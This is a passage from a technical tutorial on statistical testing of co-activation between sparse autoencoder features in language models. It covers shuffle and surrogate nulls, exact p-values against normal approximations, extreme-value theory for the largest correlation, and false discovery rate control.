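Here m is the number of tokens per document, and ρ is the correlation, between two tokens in the same document, of the quantity being averaged. For the correlation of two unrelated features, ρ is the product of their two within-document correlations. With 100 documents of 1,000 tokens and a within-document correlation of 0.1 for each feature, n_eff is 100,000 / (1 + 999 × 0.01), or about 9,100. A within-document correlation of 0.1 reduces n_eff slightly more than an autocorrelation of 0.9 does, because it doesn't decay with the distance between tokens.

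Real features can be concentrated in very few documents. If every feature fires 50 times in each of two documents and nowhere else, about 4% of unrelated pairs will share a document by chance. Those pairs fire together on about 2.5 tokens on average, 25 times the usual expectation.

### Checking whether the token-level null is too narrow

A researcher can measure the dependence directly by estimating the noise at several block lengths.

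1. For each token, multiply A's deviation from its mean by B's deviation from its mean.
2. Cut the text into blocks of L tokens and add up the products in each block.
3. Calculate the standard error of the correlation from the spread of the block sums.
4. Repeat with longer blocks, up to whole documents and beyond.

With independent tokens, the block length would make no difference apart from sampling error. If the estimated noise grows with the block length, the token-level null was too narrow. For two unrelated features whose autocorrelations start at 0.9 and decay geometrically, the formula above gives these values:

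| Block length | Blocks in 100,000 tokens | Noise relative to single tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 10,000 | 2.36 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 3.01 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 3.08 |

The noise estimate levels off once the blocks are much longer than the range over which tokens are dependent, and that level is the one to use. If the estimate is still rising when the blocks are whole documents, the documents are probably related, perhaps because many come from one website. Very long blocks leave too few blocks for a precise estimate, which is uncertain by about 7% with 100 blocks and by more than 20% with ten. Rare features fire together too seldom to check each pair separately, so it makes sense to average over a random sample of pairs.

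### Surrogates that keep runs intact

A useful surrogate moves one feature relative to the other. *Semantic burstiness across principal directions of textual variation* (2026) shuffles the words of a text and finds that the autocorrelation vanishes at every lag, but the covariances stay exactly the same because all dimensions move together. Shuffling all features together would likewise leave every co-count unchanged.

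The simplest remedy is to keep one random token from each document and discard the rest, which avoids the need for surrogates that preserve runs. The remaining tokens are as independent as the documents, so ordinary tests apply. However, this method needs many more documents. With 100 documents, the example shrinks to 100 tokens, on which a feature fires 0.1 times on average, and getting back to 100 firings per feature takes 100,000 documents. Neuroscientists could rarely collect that much data, but text is plentiful, so this is probably the best option for features that are not too rare. The token's position should be random. Duan used the last token in each passage, which shows only how features behave at the ends of passages.

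Shuffling whole documents keeps all the data. It leaves A's record unchanged and pairs each document with B's record from another random document, aligned from the first token. The co-count is recomputed after each shuffle. This preserves each feature's runs, document totals and any tendency to fire at particular positions, but removes every other link between the two features, including a shared topic. Harris tested the equivalent for neurons by shuffling whole recording sessions, and it gave accurate p-values in simulations. He sets the minimum at five sessions, which have 120 possible orders. Documents of unequal length need matching or trimming. The method also assumes that documents are interchangeable, which is false if half of them are code and the rest are news.

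A circular shift moves B's record along by a random number of tokens within each document, and whatever runs past the end returns at the start. B keeps its number of firings in each document and nearly all its runs. If both features tend to fire in the same documents, they still do in the surrogates, and only their token-by-token alignment breaks. But joining the end to the start creates a jump that the real record does not have, and in Harris's simulations this produced many more false positives than shifts without wrap-around. Two features that fire at the start of every document will also look linked under a circular shift, even if position is all they have in common.

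Yuan and Shou (2024), in *A rigorous and versatile statistical test for correlations between stationary time series*, avoid the jump by trimming:

1. Cut r tokens off each end of A's record.
2. Slide a window of the same length along B's record, from r tokens early to r tokens late, and calculate the correlation at each of the 2r + 1 positions.
3. Count the positions, including the unshifted one, where the correlation is at least as high as it is without a shift. Call this number c.
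4. Reject independence at level α if c/(r + 1) is no greater than α.

Dividing by r + 1 instead of 2r + 1 accounts for neighbouring shifts giving nearly identical results. Harris and, independently, Yuan and Shou proved that the false-positive rate cannot exceed α if the shifted series is stationary, meaning that its statistical behaviour does not depend on position. On the on/off series described above, this test wrongly rejected independence for 10 of 1,000 unrelated pairs and detected 869 of 1,000 related ones. In Yuan and Shou's simulations, every other test they tried, including circular shifts and a block bootstrap of one series, had a false-positive rate above 5% in at least one stationary system.

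The guarantee is weaker for language models because their activations are not stationary, as Lubana and colleagues found. The test cannot give a p-value below 1/(r + 1), so it suits a shortlist of pairs rather than all 134 million, as does simulation with swaps or trades.

Block permutation cuts B's record into blocks of, for example, 100 tokens and shuffles the blocks. Most runs shorter than a block survive, but longer dependence does not, so short blocks bring back the original problem and very long ones leave little to shuffle. The noise check above gives a sensible length. Shuffling blocks only within a document also keeps the document totals, though it still scrambles position. Firouzi, Wei and Hero (2014), in *Spectral Correlation Hub Screening of Multivariate Time Series*, instead test the Fourier components of a series, which become nearly independent if the series is stationary and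 Gaussian, but rare on/off features are far from Gaussian.

The block bootstrap usually measures uncertainty rather than simulating a null. It draws blocks, ideally whole documents, with replacement and keeps A and B together, which preserves their association. The spread of phi over many resamples estimates how much phi would vary with another sample of text. This works poorly if a few documents dominate. If all of a pair's joint firings come from one document out of 100, about 37% of resamples miss that document and give a co-count of zero. If the pair never fires together in the original sample, every resample gives zero, and the bootstrap wrongly suggests no uncertainty. The Transmitter's *Nonsense correlations and how to avoid them* warns that the bootstrap looks "seductively simple" but can fail.

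A test set for co-activation should consist of documents that the original analysis did not use, because holding out some of the tokens does not solve the problem of dependence. Harris tried to predict a behavioural variable from unrelated neurons and tested the predictions on held-out time points. When the time points were chosen at random, the neurons appeared to improve the predictions in every simulation. When they were held out in continuous stretches, the neurons still appeared to do so in 54% of simulations for an on/off variable and 92% for a graded one.

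### Association within a topic and because of a topic

Two features can fire together just because both respond to the same topic. For each feature in their persistent SAE, Luo and colleagues identified eight partners, the features whose firing within 16 tokens of it most exceeded chance. They then followed a passage on one subject with a new document on either the same subject or a different one. The partners of features from the first passage were more active when the subject stayed the same, and the difference lasted up to 256 tokens into the new document. Random features with similar firing rates and persistence showed no difference. The subject probably explains the partners' extra activity, since both continuations started a new document.

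To test for an association within topics, divide the tokens into strata by topic or source and calculate the expected co-count separately in each. If stratum s has n_s tokens, and the two features fire a_s and b_s times in it, the expected co-count is

Σ a_s b_s / n_s.

Suppose that 1,000 of the 100,000 tokens come from recipes, and that two features each fire 90 times in the recipes and 10 times elsewhere. The expected co-count without strata is 0.1. Treating the recipes as a separate stratum raises it to 90 × 90 / 1,000 + 10 × 10 / 99,000, or about 8.1. An observed co-count of 9 is 90 times the unstratified expectation but close to the stratified one, so the recipes are enough to explain it. A co-count of 30 would point to an association within the topic. The stratified test can also detect avoidance. A co-count of zero is unremarkable when 0.1 is expected, but when 8.1 is expected its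 probability is about 1 in 7,400, if tokens within each stratum are independent.

Tokens within a document usually aren't independent, so the p-value should come from shuffling whole documents within each stratum and adding up the co-counts across strata. This requires stratum labels that apply to whole documents. Harris warns that session shuffling does not work when a third variable changes during the recording and is related to both of the others. A topic that shifts halfway through a document creates the same problem.

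The strata also should be neither too wide nor too narrow. A stratum for all code would still mix Python with SQL, so two features that both activate mostly on SQL would look linked within it. Very narrow strata can remove the association under study, since a topic defined finely enough nearly coincides with the features that respond to it. The narrowest option is to treat each document as its own stratum, in which case shifts within documents are the natural surrogates. The stratum labels should come from outside the SAE, for instance from the source of each document, because labels based on the features under test would make the test partly circular.

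## Testing one pair and the strongest of all pairs

The feature-wise shuffle gives an exact p-value for any single pair without simulation. This section treats tokens as independent, but when features fire in runs, chance produces many more strong pairs than independence would predict.

### The chance distribution of one co-count

Suppose feature A fires on a of the n tokens and feature B on b. Leave A's firings where they are and drop B's onto b different tokens at random. Write C(n, b) for the number of ways to choose b items from n. For a co-count of exactly k, k of B's firings must land on A's tokens and the other b − k on the tokens where A is silent, so

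P(k) = C(a, k) × C(n − a, b − k) / C(n, b).

This is the hypergeometric distribution. Summing P(k) over the observed co-count and every higher one gives the p-value of Fisher's exact test. Only this upper tail is useful for rare features, since most unrelated pairs share no tokens anyway.

The factorials look forbidding for 100,000 tokens, but a program needs them only once per pair of firing totals, because each probability follows from the one before:

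P(k) / P(k − 1) = (a − k + 1)(b − k + 1) / (k(n − a − b + k)).

In *On Log-Likelihood-Ratios and the Significance of Rare Events*, Moore used this shortcut to find words that translate each other in 500,000 pairs of English and French sentences. The exact test took 66.7 minutes and an approximation took 57.4, so Moore saw no reason to use the approximation.

When both features are rare, the ratio is close to λ/k, where λ = ab/n is the expected co-count. The Poisson distribution, P(k) = e^(−λ) λᵏ/k!, has exactly this ratio. It slightly overstates the tail because it ignores that each joint firing leaves one fewer firing of A and one fewer of B to coincide. In the 16,384-feature example, going from four shared tokens to five multiplies the probability by 0.0185 under the exact test and by 0.0200 under the Poisson.

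The Poisson version needs only the expected co-count λ, so it also works with a null that gives each pair a different λ, such as one that accounts for topics or for tokens on which many features are active. Holtsberg and Willners used this method for words that occur in the same sentence. They calculated the expected count, which uneven sentence lengths raise substantially, and then computed the p-value from a Poisson distribution.

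For the example, with 134,209,536 pairs and no real associations, the two distributions give these numbers:

| Shared tokens | Phi | z-score | Pairs with at least this many (Poisson) | The same (exact test) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.009 | 2.8 | 12.8 million | 12.8 million |
| 2 | 0.019 | 6.0 | 628,000 | 617,000 |
| 3 | 0.029 | 9.2 | 20,800 | 19,600 |
| 4 | 0.039 | 12.3 | 516 | 460 |
| 5 | 0.049 | 15.5 | 10 | 8 |
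| 6 | 0.059 | 18.7 | 0.17 | 0.13 |

So chance alone produces about eight pairs that share five or more tokens. Each has a z-score of at least 15.5, which most researchers would accept without further checks.

With this many pairs, many will pass the usual significance levels by chance. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026), which applies SAEs to models of gene activity, computes PMI for all pairs of features over 4,056,351 positions and keeps the pairs that reach p < 0.001 under a permutation null. In the example here, that threshold would keep every pair with three or more shared tokens, and about 19,600 pairs would meet it by chance.

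The exact test is also stricter than its nominal level because co-counts are whole numbers. A pair that shares one token has a p-value of 0.095 and a pair that shares two has a p-value of 0.0046, so only pairs that share at least two tokens pass a cut-off of 0.05. As a result, 617,000 unrelated pairs pass, compared with 6.7 million if the statistic were continuous.

### Where z-scores fail

A z-score is the observed co-count minus the expected one, divided by the standard deviation under the null, which is about √λ for rare features. It nearly equals √n times phi. For a pair with five shared tokens and a z-score of 15.5, the normal distribution gives a probability of about 10⁻⁵⁴, while the exact test gives 6.3 × 10⁻⁸.

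Linguists ran into this problem when they began counting words by computer. In *Accurate Methods for the Statistics of Surprise and Coincidence*, Dunning (1993) compared the true probability of seeing a word at least once in 100 words of text with the normal approximation. When the expected count is 0.1, the true probability is 0.095 and the approximation gives 0.0022, which is too small by a factor of about 40. When the expected count is 0.01, it is too small by a factor of about 4 × 10²⁰. Because the error grows so much as words get rarer, no fixed correction can remove it.

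Fisher's z-transform, a common correction for correlations, does not help either, because the problem comes from the rarity of the features rather than the size of the correlation. The transform replaces a correlation r with ½ log((1 + r)/(1 − r)) and multiplies the result by √(n − 3). This corrects the skew in the distribution of large correlations between normally distributed variables but leaves small correlations almost unchanged. For the pair with five shared tokens, the z-score goes from 15.51 to 15.52.

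*Asymptotic control of FWER under Gaussian assumption* (Achard, Borgnat and Gannaz, 2020) compares this transform with three other statistics for testing correlations. One of them averages the product of the two variables over all observations and divides by a standard error estimated from those products. For rare on/off features, the result is about (k − λ)/√k. The pair with five shared tokens then scores only 2.2, equivalent to a p-value of 0.014, and a pair would need about 36 shared tokens to score 6. The theory behind all four statistics requires enough data for them to be approximately Gaussian. Rare features fall far short of that, so two statistics with the same limiting distribution can give p-values that differ by 50 orders of magnitude.

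Dunning's own remedy works much better. It is the log-likelihood ratio, which sums over the four cells of the two-by-two table:

G² = 2 Σ (observed) × log(observed / expected).

For the same pair, G² is 29.8, which gives a p-value of about 2.4 × 10⁻⁸, within a factor of three of the exact p-value. Moore found larger errors in the word data, where p-values estimated from likelihood ratios understated the number of chance pairs by up to a factor of eight.

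How common must features be before the normal approximation is safe? The usual rule asks for a variance above 5, but that rule concerns the middle of the distribution. A search over 134 million pairs uses the far tail, around z = 6 and beyond. Shao and Zhou (2014), in *Necessary and sufficient conditions for the asymptotic distributions of coherence*, use a classical result that describes the error there. For rare on/off features it reduces to

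true tail / normal tail ≈ exp(z³ / (6√λ)),

provided that λ is large. The next table gives the ratio calculated directly from the Poisson distribution.

| Expected co-count | Co-count with z ≈ 6 | True probability divided by the normal one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2 | 5,000,000 |
| 1 | 7 | 84,000 |
| 10 | 29 | 800 |
| 100 | 160 | 21 |
| 1,000 | 1,190 | 3 |
| 10,000 | 10,600 | 1.5 |

The normal approximation is tolerable at an expected co-count of about 1,000 and good at 10,000. Two features with firing rates of 0.001 reach 1,000 only after a billion tokens. The exact test takes so little compute that there is almost no reason to use z-scores on SAE features, except to sort pairs with equal firing rates.

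### The largest correlation among independent variables

Statisticians have worked out how large the strongest of all correlations should be when nothing is related. The main result fits on one line. If p is the number of variables and n the number of observations, the largest correlation is about

2√(log p / n).

The formula follows from a rough argument. For one unrelated pair, √n times the correlation behaves like a standard normal variable, so its absolute value exceeds x with probability roughly e^(−x²/2). There are about p²/2 pairs, so the expected number beyond x drops to about one when x²/2 = 2 log p, or x = 2√(log p). Dividing by √n gives the formula, 2√(log p / n).

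To get a full distribution for the maximum, count the pairs beyond a high threshold. Such pairs are rare and nearly independent of each other, so their number is close to Poisson, and the chance of finding none is e to the power of minus the expected number. (The same count underlies the screening theory of Hero and Rajaratnam (2011), in *Large Scale Correlation Screening*.) Jiang (2004), in *The asymptotic distributions of the largest entries of sample correlation matrices*, proved a limit of this kind for n and p growing in proportion. In the form that Cai and Jiang (2011), in *Limiting Laws of Coherence of Random Matrices*, give it, with L for the largest correlation in absolute value,

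nL² − 4 log p + log log p

has the limiting distribution F(y) = exp(−e^(−y/2)/√(8π)). This is a Gumbel distribution, the usual one for the largest of many values with thin tails.

All versions of the theorem restrict how often very large values may occur. Jiang required the average of |x| raised to a power slightly above 30 to be finite, and later papers such as *On Jiang's asymptotic distribution of the largest entry* (2010) worked on weakening this requirement. Cai and Jiang allowed p to be far larger than n but required large values to be exponentially rare. If the variables are bounded, the Gumbel limit holds as long as log p is small compared with the cube root of n. Shao and Zhou then found exactly how thin the tails must be for the 2√(log p / n) law to hold.

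On/off features take only the values 0 and 1 and meet all these conditions, but the formula still fails badly for the running example. With 16,384 features, log p is 9.70, so the formula gives 2√(9.70/100,000) = 0.0197. Under the Gumbel distribution, the largest phi falls between 0.0176 and 0.0198 in nine datasets out of ten. But a phi of 0.0197 corresponds to about two shared tokens, which 617,000 pairs reach by chance. By the exact test, the largest co-count is five in about 88% of datasets and six in nearly all the rest, so the largest phi is usually 0.049 and sometimes 0.059.

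The theorem is true, but it describes what happens as n grows while the variables keep the same distribution. For a firing rate of 0.001, 100,000 tokens is too few for the limit to apply. Shao and Zhou note that convergence to a Gumbel distribution is typically slow, and they suggest taking the cut-off from the chi-square distribution instead. That does not help here, since the chi-square cut-off for a 5% test is again 0.0198. They also give a correction for skewed variables, which raises the expected value of nL² by

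(8κ²/3)(log p)^(3/2) / √n,

where κ is the skewness of one variable. An on/off feature with a firing rate of 0.001 has a skewness of about 31.6, and the correction comes to 254. The main term, 4 log p, is only 38.8. A correction more than six times as large as the main term is a sign that the approximation has broken down. With enough tokens for an expected co-count of 1,000, it would shrink to about 2.5 and raise the predicted maximum by some 3%.

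The formula is therefore a sensible benchmark for neurons with dense, well-behaved activations and a poor one for rare features. In either case, a largest correlation above the benchmark rejects only the hypothesis that all the variables are independent, which few people believe about a trained model. When some variables are related, the benchmark can change. Jiang and Pham (2023), in *Asymptotic Distributions of Largest Pearson Correlation Coefficients under Dependent Structures*, studied variables arranged in a sequence, each correlated with its neighbours, and found that the distribution of the largest correlation changes form when that dependence passes a critical strength.

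### Comparing the whole tail

The maximum uses only one of the 134 million pairs. Counting the pairs beyond each of several thresholds and comparing the counts with those expected by chance is more informative.

Suppose an English word and a French word each occur in only one of Moore's 500,000 sentence pairs, and it is the same one. The exact p-value is 1/500,000, or 0.000002, which looks decisive. But the data had 17,379 English and 22,512 French words that occur only once. They form 391,236,048 possible word pairs, of which about 782.5 should coincide by chance. The data contained 19,312 such coincidences. Most of them are therefore meaningful, but chance accounts for about 4%, so the evidence for each one is about 20,000 times weaker than its p-value suggests.

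The same comparison for SAE features takes four steps.

1. Convert every co-count into an exact p-value, which puts pairs with different firing rates on one scale.
2. Shuffle each feature separately, recompute all the p-values, and repeat this 20 times or so.
3. At a series of thresholds, such as 10⁻³, 10⁻⁴ and so on, count the pairs at or below the threshold in the real data and in each shuffled dataset.
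4. Plot the real counts and the range of the shuffled counts against the threshold, both on logarithmic scales.

Twenty shuffles are enough because each one supplies 134 million unrelated pairs. The combined 2.7 billion pairs show the tail of the null distribution down to probabilities of about 10⁻⁹.

A quantile plot shows the same information by plotting the sorted real p-values against the sorted shuffled ones, again on logarithmic scales. If the null model is right, the points follow the diagonal. With rare features they form a staircase, because all pairs with the same firing rates and the same number of shared tokens have the same p-value. These ties also make the textbook version of the plot, which compares p-values with a uniform distribution, misleading here, since about 90% of pairs share no token and have a p-value of exactly 1.

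The point where the real and shuffled curves separate is a clue to the cause. A gap that opens only in the extreme tail suggests a limited number of strong associations. If the real counts are already too high at one or two shared tokens, something affects nearly every pair, and uneven token totals are the first cause to check. In the earlier calculation where 10% of the tokens hold half of all firings, more than a thousand pairs, rather than eight, would share five or more tokens. Repeating the comparison with surrogates that preserve both margins would show whether the gap closes.

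A formal version of this comparison is higher criticism. Hall and Jin (2010), in *Innovated Higher Criticism for Detecting Sparse Signals in Correlated Noise*, define it as the largest standardised excess of small p-values. For small thresholds, this is roughly the maximum of

(observed count − expected count) / √(expected count).

If 30 pairs in the example shared five or more tokens against the 8.5 expected, the excess at that threshold would be 7.4 standard deviations. Higher criticism can detect that a few weak associations exist, but it can't identify them. Hall and Jin warn that the standard version performs poorly when the noise is correlated, so it is best to set the cut-off by computing the same maximum in each shuffled dataset.

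Random pairs of real features make a weaker baseline than shuffled features. Li and colleagues computed phi between each feature and its neighbours in the dictionary (the features with the most similar directions), and between each feature and one random partner. Neighbours had higher phi than random partners, and the difference was clearer in layer 12 than in layer 0. The comparison is fair for their question, because long documents and tokens where many features fire affect both groups. It cannot show whether features in general fire together more often than expected by chance, because random pairs include any real associations too. One random partner per feature also gives only as many pairs as there are features, which is too few to estimate the far tail.

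Occasionally, real data can serve as the null. Achard and colleagues tested their procedures on brain scans of dead rats, in which every correlation has to be noise.

### Heavy tails from mixed firing rates

Every feature in the running example fires at the same rate. Suppose instead that half of the 16,384 features fire on 10 tokens each and the other half on 1,000, still with no associations. There are 33.6 million pairs of rare features, and about 33,500 of them share a token by chance. One shared token out of ten gives a phi of 0.1. The strongest chance pair among the common features shares about 31 tokens, compared with an expected 10, but its phi is only 0.02. The top 33,500 pairs by phi would therefore all be pairs of rare features that share a token by chance, usually only one.

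A histogram of these phi coefficients has a very heavy tail, which comes only from mixing pairs whose chance distributions have different shapes. The standard deviation of phi under the null is about 1/√n, or 0.003, whatever the firing rates, so the rare pairs would be more than 30 standard deviations out on a normal curve with the correct variance. Someone who compared the histogram with that curve could easily conclude, wrongly, that the model contains thousands of strong associations.

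Geneticists found a related problem, but with the opposite bias. Wang, Hicks and Hansen (2022), in *Addressing the mean-correlation relationship in co-expression analysis*, sorted genes from human tissue into ten bins by activity and examined the correlations within each bin. All ten distributions were centred on zero, but those for more active genes were wider. Taking the top 0.1% of all correlations therefore selected mostly pairs of highly active genes. Known interactions between proteins are not concentrated among highly active genes in this way, so Wang and colleagues concluded that the pattern was a technical bias. They correct for it by adjusting the correlations in each part of the matrix to match a common reference distribution.

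For on/off features, the exact test already makes the adjustment, since it uses both firing totals. If a study has to rank pairs by phi, PMI or Jaccard similarity, Moore's method gives the right comparison for any of them. The method groups features by firing total. For each combination of two totals, it calculates the chance of a score above the threshold and multiplies it by the number of pairs with those totals. The sum of these products is the number of pairs expected to exceed the threshold by chance. This number is slightly too high if many pairs are really associated, because the method treats all pairs as unrelated.

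Changing the measure can also change the conclusion. Mainali, Slud and colleagues (2022), in *A better index for analysis of co-occurrence and similarity*, reanalysed published ecological data with an index designed not to depend on how common each species is, and drew very different biological inferences from those based on Jaccard similarity.

### What graded activations add

So far we have treated each feature as either on or off. Balcells and colleagues also computed Pearson correlations from the graded activations, and a few large values can dominate such correlations.

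Suppose two features from the running example are each active on 100 tokens, with an activation of 1 on 99 of them and 20 on the other. The only token they share is the one where both reach 20. Ignoring the means, which are tiny, the sum of products is 20² = 400 and each feature's sum of squares is 99 + 400 = 499, so the correlation is about 0.80. With on/off values, the same shared token gives a phi of 0.009.

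Such pairs also arise by chance. If every feature had one activation with a value of 20 on a random token, any two features would have theirs on the same token with a probability of 1 in 100,000. Across all pairs, about 1,340 unrelated pairs would then have a correlation of 0.80. Shuffling each feature's graded values separately reproduces these chance correlations, but the formula for the largest correlation still gives 0.0197.

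In real models, large values also tend to fall in the same places. Massive activations are unusually large values confined to a few coordinates and a few tokens. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) found that a single direction carries between 70% and 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of ten language models. Two neurons that each take 90% of their variance from that direction, and are otherwise unrelated, have a correlation of either 0.9 or −0.9. The same direction would correlate thousands of neurons at once.

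Leaving out the first token of each text is a simple precaution. In Llama-3.1-8B it cuts the dominant direction's share from 97% to 3%, but in Qwen-2.5-7B the share stays at 99.7%. The precaution also matters for on/off data. Delisle and Tan report 62 SAE features in Llama that fire almost exclusively at the first position. Many of the 1,891 pairs they form may look strongly associated only because both features fire there.

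Replacing values with their ranks is the standard defence against outliers. Han, Chen and Liu (2014), in *Distribution-Free Tests of Independence in High Dimensions*, showed that the largest of many rank correlations, such as Spearman's or Kendall's, also has a Gumbel limit. *High dimensional consistent independence testing with maxima of rank correlations* (2018) extends this to rank measures that can detect any form of dependence, and requires only that the variables be continuous. Neurons easily meet this condition, but SAE features do not, because a feature with a firing rate of 0.001 is tied at zero on 99,900 of the 100,000 tokens. Those tokens all receive their average rank, about 50,000, while the 100 active tokens receive ranks from 99,901 to 100,000. The rank differences among active tokens are negligible next to the gap between active and inactive tokens, so Spearman's correlation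 is nearly identical to phi. Ranks protect against outliers here only by discarding almost all of the graded information.

Winsorising keeps more of the magnitude information by capping each feature's activations at a high percentile, such as the 95th, before computing the correlation. The percentile has to be computed only over tokens where the feature is active. Over all tokens, even the 99th percentile of a rare feature is zero, and capping there would erase the feature. In the example with one activation of 20, the cap reduces that value to 1 and the correlation drops from 0.80 to 0.009. No simple formula gives the p-value of a capped correlation, so it has to come from shuffling the capped values. When capping makes a correlation drop this much, a handful of tokens produced it, and the researcher can read them.

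## Controlling false discoveries over all pairs

Even with exact p-values, which of the 134 million pairs to report depends on the kind of error a researcher wants to avoid. The family-wise error rate is the probability of reporting at least one false pair. The false discovery proportion is the share of false pairs among those reported in a single dataset. The false discovery rate (FDR) is the expected value of that proportion, or its average over many hypothetical repeats of the study.

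For most co-activation studies, controlling the FDR is better than controlling the family-wise error rate, because a graph with thousands of edges is still useful if a few per cent of them are wrong. Family-wise control is appropriate when the claim is about one particular pair.

### Bonferroni and Benjamini-Hochberg

The Bonferroni correction, used earlier, controls the family-wise error rate by setting the cut-off at 0.05 divided by the number of pairs. In the 16,384-feature example, the cut-off is 3.7 × 10⁻¹⁰, so a pair needs seven shared tokens to pass. Six are not enough, even though the expected co-count is only 0.1, because about one dataset in eight would contain a pair with six shared tokens by chance.

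Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg published their procedure for controlling the FDR in 1995. For m pairs and a target of 5%:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the i-th smallest with 0.05 × i/m.
3. Find the largest i for which the p-value is at or below this limit.
4. Report that pair and every pair with a smaller p-value.

With five p-values of 0.004, 0.028, 0.029, 0.2 and 0.7, the limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05. The second p-value is above its limit, but the third is below its limit, so the first three all count as discoveries.

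The p-value cut-off rises with the number of discoveries. With 10,000 discoveries in the running example, it is 3.7 × 10⁻⁶, which a pair with four shared tokens just meets. Because co-counts are whole numbers, the procedure amounts to choosing a minimum co-count. The last column shows how many pairs must reach each minimum before Benjamini-Hochberg accepts them.

| Minimum co-count | Exact p-value | Pairs expected by chance | Pairs needed at a 5% target |
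|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0046 | 617,000 | 12.3 million |
| 3 | 0.00015 | 19,600 | 392,000 |
| 4 | 3.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 460 | 9,200 |
| 5 | 6.3 × 10⁻⁸ | 8.5 | 170 |
| 6 | 9.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.13 | 3 |

The same arithmetic estimates the FDR at any cut-off as the number of pairs expected by chance divided by the number found. Suppose 20,000 pairs share four or more tokens. The Poisson null predicts 516, so the estimated FDR is 516 / 20,000, or 2.6%. *Information-incorporated gene network construction with FDR control* uses this ratio for links between genes. Hero and Rajaratnam point out that their Poisson limit gives the FDR at a given correlation threshold.

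The 2.6% is an average over all 20,000 pairs. If 6,000 of them share exactly four tokens, chance accounts for about 506 of those, or 8.4%. Among the other 14,000, which share five or more, chance accounts for about ten, or 0.07%.

A low estimated FDR also doesn't show that the null model was the right one. In the earlier case, 10% of the tokens hold half of all firings and no two features have any particular connection. About 22,500 pairs would then share four or more tokens, while the feature-wise null still predicts 516. The estimated FDR for these pairs is therefore 2.3%, even though busy tokens explain all of them.

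### Getting p-values that are small enough

A permutation test with N shuffles cannot give a p-value below 1/(N + 1). With a thousand shuffles, Benjamini-Hochberg would count pairs with the smallest possible p-value as discoveries only if about 2.7 million pairs had it. Reaching a p-value of 3.7 × 10⁻⁶ takes about 268,000 shuffles of the whole matrix.

Pooling the shuffled values of all pairs, as in the tail comparison above, solves this. Liu and Shao (2014) proved in *Phase Transition and Regularized Bootstrap in Large Scale t-tests* that a single resample can be enough when every p-value is computed from the pooled values. Estimating each p-value separately takes roughly as many resamples as there are tests. Co-counts are comparable only between pairs with similar firing totals, so the pool should contain either raw scores from such pairs or exact p-values.

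Another option is to fit a curve, usually a generalised Pareto distribution, to a pair's largest shuffled values and extrapolate. This can work for graded activations, but estimating a one-in-a-million probability from 1,000 shuffles requires the curve to hold at probabilities a thousand times smaller than the shuffles can estimate directly. For on/off features, the exact test makes both methods unnecessary unless the null has to preserve runs or token totals.

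Normal p-values can fail to control the FDR. Liu and Shao showed that they keep it on target as long as the logarithm of the number of tests is small compared with the cube root of the sample size. Beyond that point, skewed data can push the FDR towards 100%. The features in the running example are too skewed for this comparison to be reliable, even though the logarithm is 18.7 and the cube root is 46. A pair with one shared token has a z-score of 2.8 and a one-sided normal p-value of 0.0022. About 12.8 million unrelated pairs share at least one token, which raises the Benjamini-Hochberg limit to 0.0048, so the procedure would accept all of them as discoveries.

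### Zeros and ties

Roughly 90% of pairs share no token, and these all have a p-value of 1. Software that estimates the proportion of unrelated pairs from the p-values above 0.5 usually divides their share by 0.5, which gives an impossible 181% here. Capping the result at 100% does no harm, but the data then don't inform the estimate.

Some pairs can never be significant because one of the features fires too rarely. In a sample of 100,000 tokens, if one feature fires on one token and the other on 100, the smallest possible p-value is 100/100,000, or 0.001. A researcher can drop such pairs before counting the tests, because the decision uses only the firing totals, not the co-counts. If half of the features fired only once, this would remove about three quarters of all pairs and raise the Bonferroni cut-off about fourfold.

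Avoidance is even harder to detect. Two features that never fire together have a lower-tail p-value of about e^(−λ), where λ is the expected co-count. This p-value falls below 3.7 × 10⁻⁶ only if λ is at least 12.5. If the two features are equally frequent, each must fire on more than 1,100 of the 100,000 tokens to reach that λ. A graph of rare features will therefore contain almost no negative edges, even if the features avoid each other.

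### Pairs that share a feature

Each feature in the example belongs to 16,383 pairs, so the 134 million tests are not all independent. This matters little under the feature-wise shuffle. The shuffle places B and C independently on the tokens where A fires, so the co-count of A and B carries no information about the co-count of A and C. Dependence arises only among pairs that form a closed loop, such as A with B, B with C, and C with A.

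The problem is serious in real dictionaries because they contain near-copies of features. Suppose the 16,384 features consist of 2,048 groups of eight identical features, with no association between groups. An average of about 8.5 false pairs would still share five or more tokens by chance. But if one feature shares that many tokens with a feature in another group, all eight features in its group do so with all eight in the other, so false pairs come in blocks of 64. About 88% of datasets would have no false pairs, and most of the others would have 64.

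Kanduri, Mamica and colleagues found this pattern in biological data (*Beware of counter-intuitive levels of false discoveries in datasets with strong intra-correlations*, 2025). They shuffled the group labels of real datasets, so that every finding had to be false, and then applied Benjamini-Hochberg. For a dataset of about 65 metabolites, around 96% of the shuffled versions gave no findings, but in some of the others as many as 85% of the metabolites came out significant. The FDR was still below 5%, as Benjamini-Hochberg is designed to ensure, because the FDR is an average over datasets. A researcher who finds thousands of edges in a single dataset therefore can't assume that some of them are real.

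The mathematical guarantees concern the false discovery rate (FDR), which is the average proportion of false discoveries among the reported pairs. *False Discovery Rate Control Under General Dependence By Symmetrized Data Aggregation* (Du, Guo and colleagues, 2020) summarises the known cases. Benjamini-Hochberg controls the FDR when the tests are independent, when they satisfy a particular form of positive dependence, and, for large numbers of tests, under several kinds of weak dependence. A TopK SAE limits how many features can be active on each input, so one feature's activation can exclude another's, and the co-counts need not be positively dependent.

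Strong positive dependence can make the procedure too conservative on average. Das and Bhandari (2023), in *Optimal test statistic under normality assumption*, simulated 5,000 equally correlated tests, of which 1% had a real effect. With a target FDR of 5%, the actual FDR was 4.2% at a correlation of 0.2 and 1.7% at 0.8.

In 2001 Benjamini and Daniel Yekutieli proved that a stricter version of the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure controls the false discovery rate under any dependence between tests. It divides the target rate by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m, which is about 19.3 for 134,209,536 pairs, so a 5% target becomes 0.26%. Du and colleagues say this adjustment is often too conservative. Kanduri and colleagues found that it detected fewer real effects than Benjamini-Hochberg but also had fewer and milder bursts of false discoveries.

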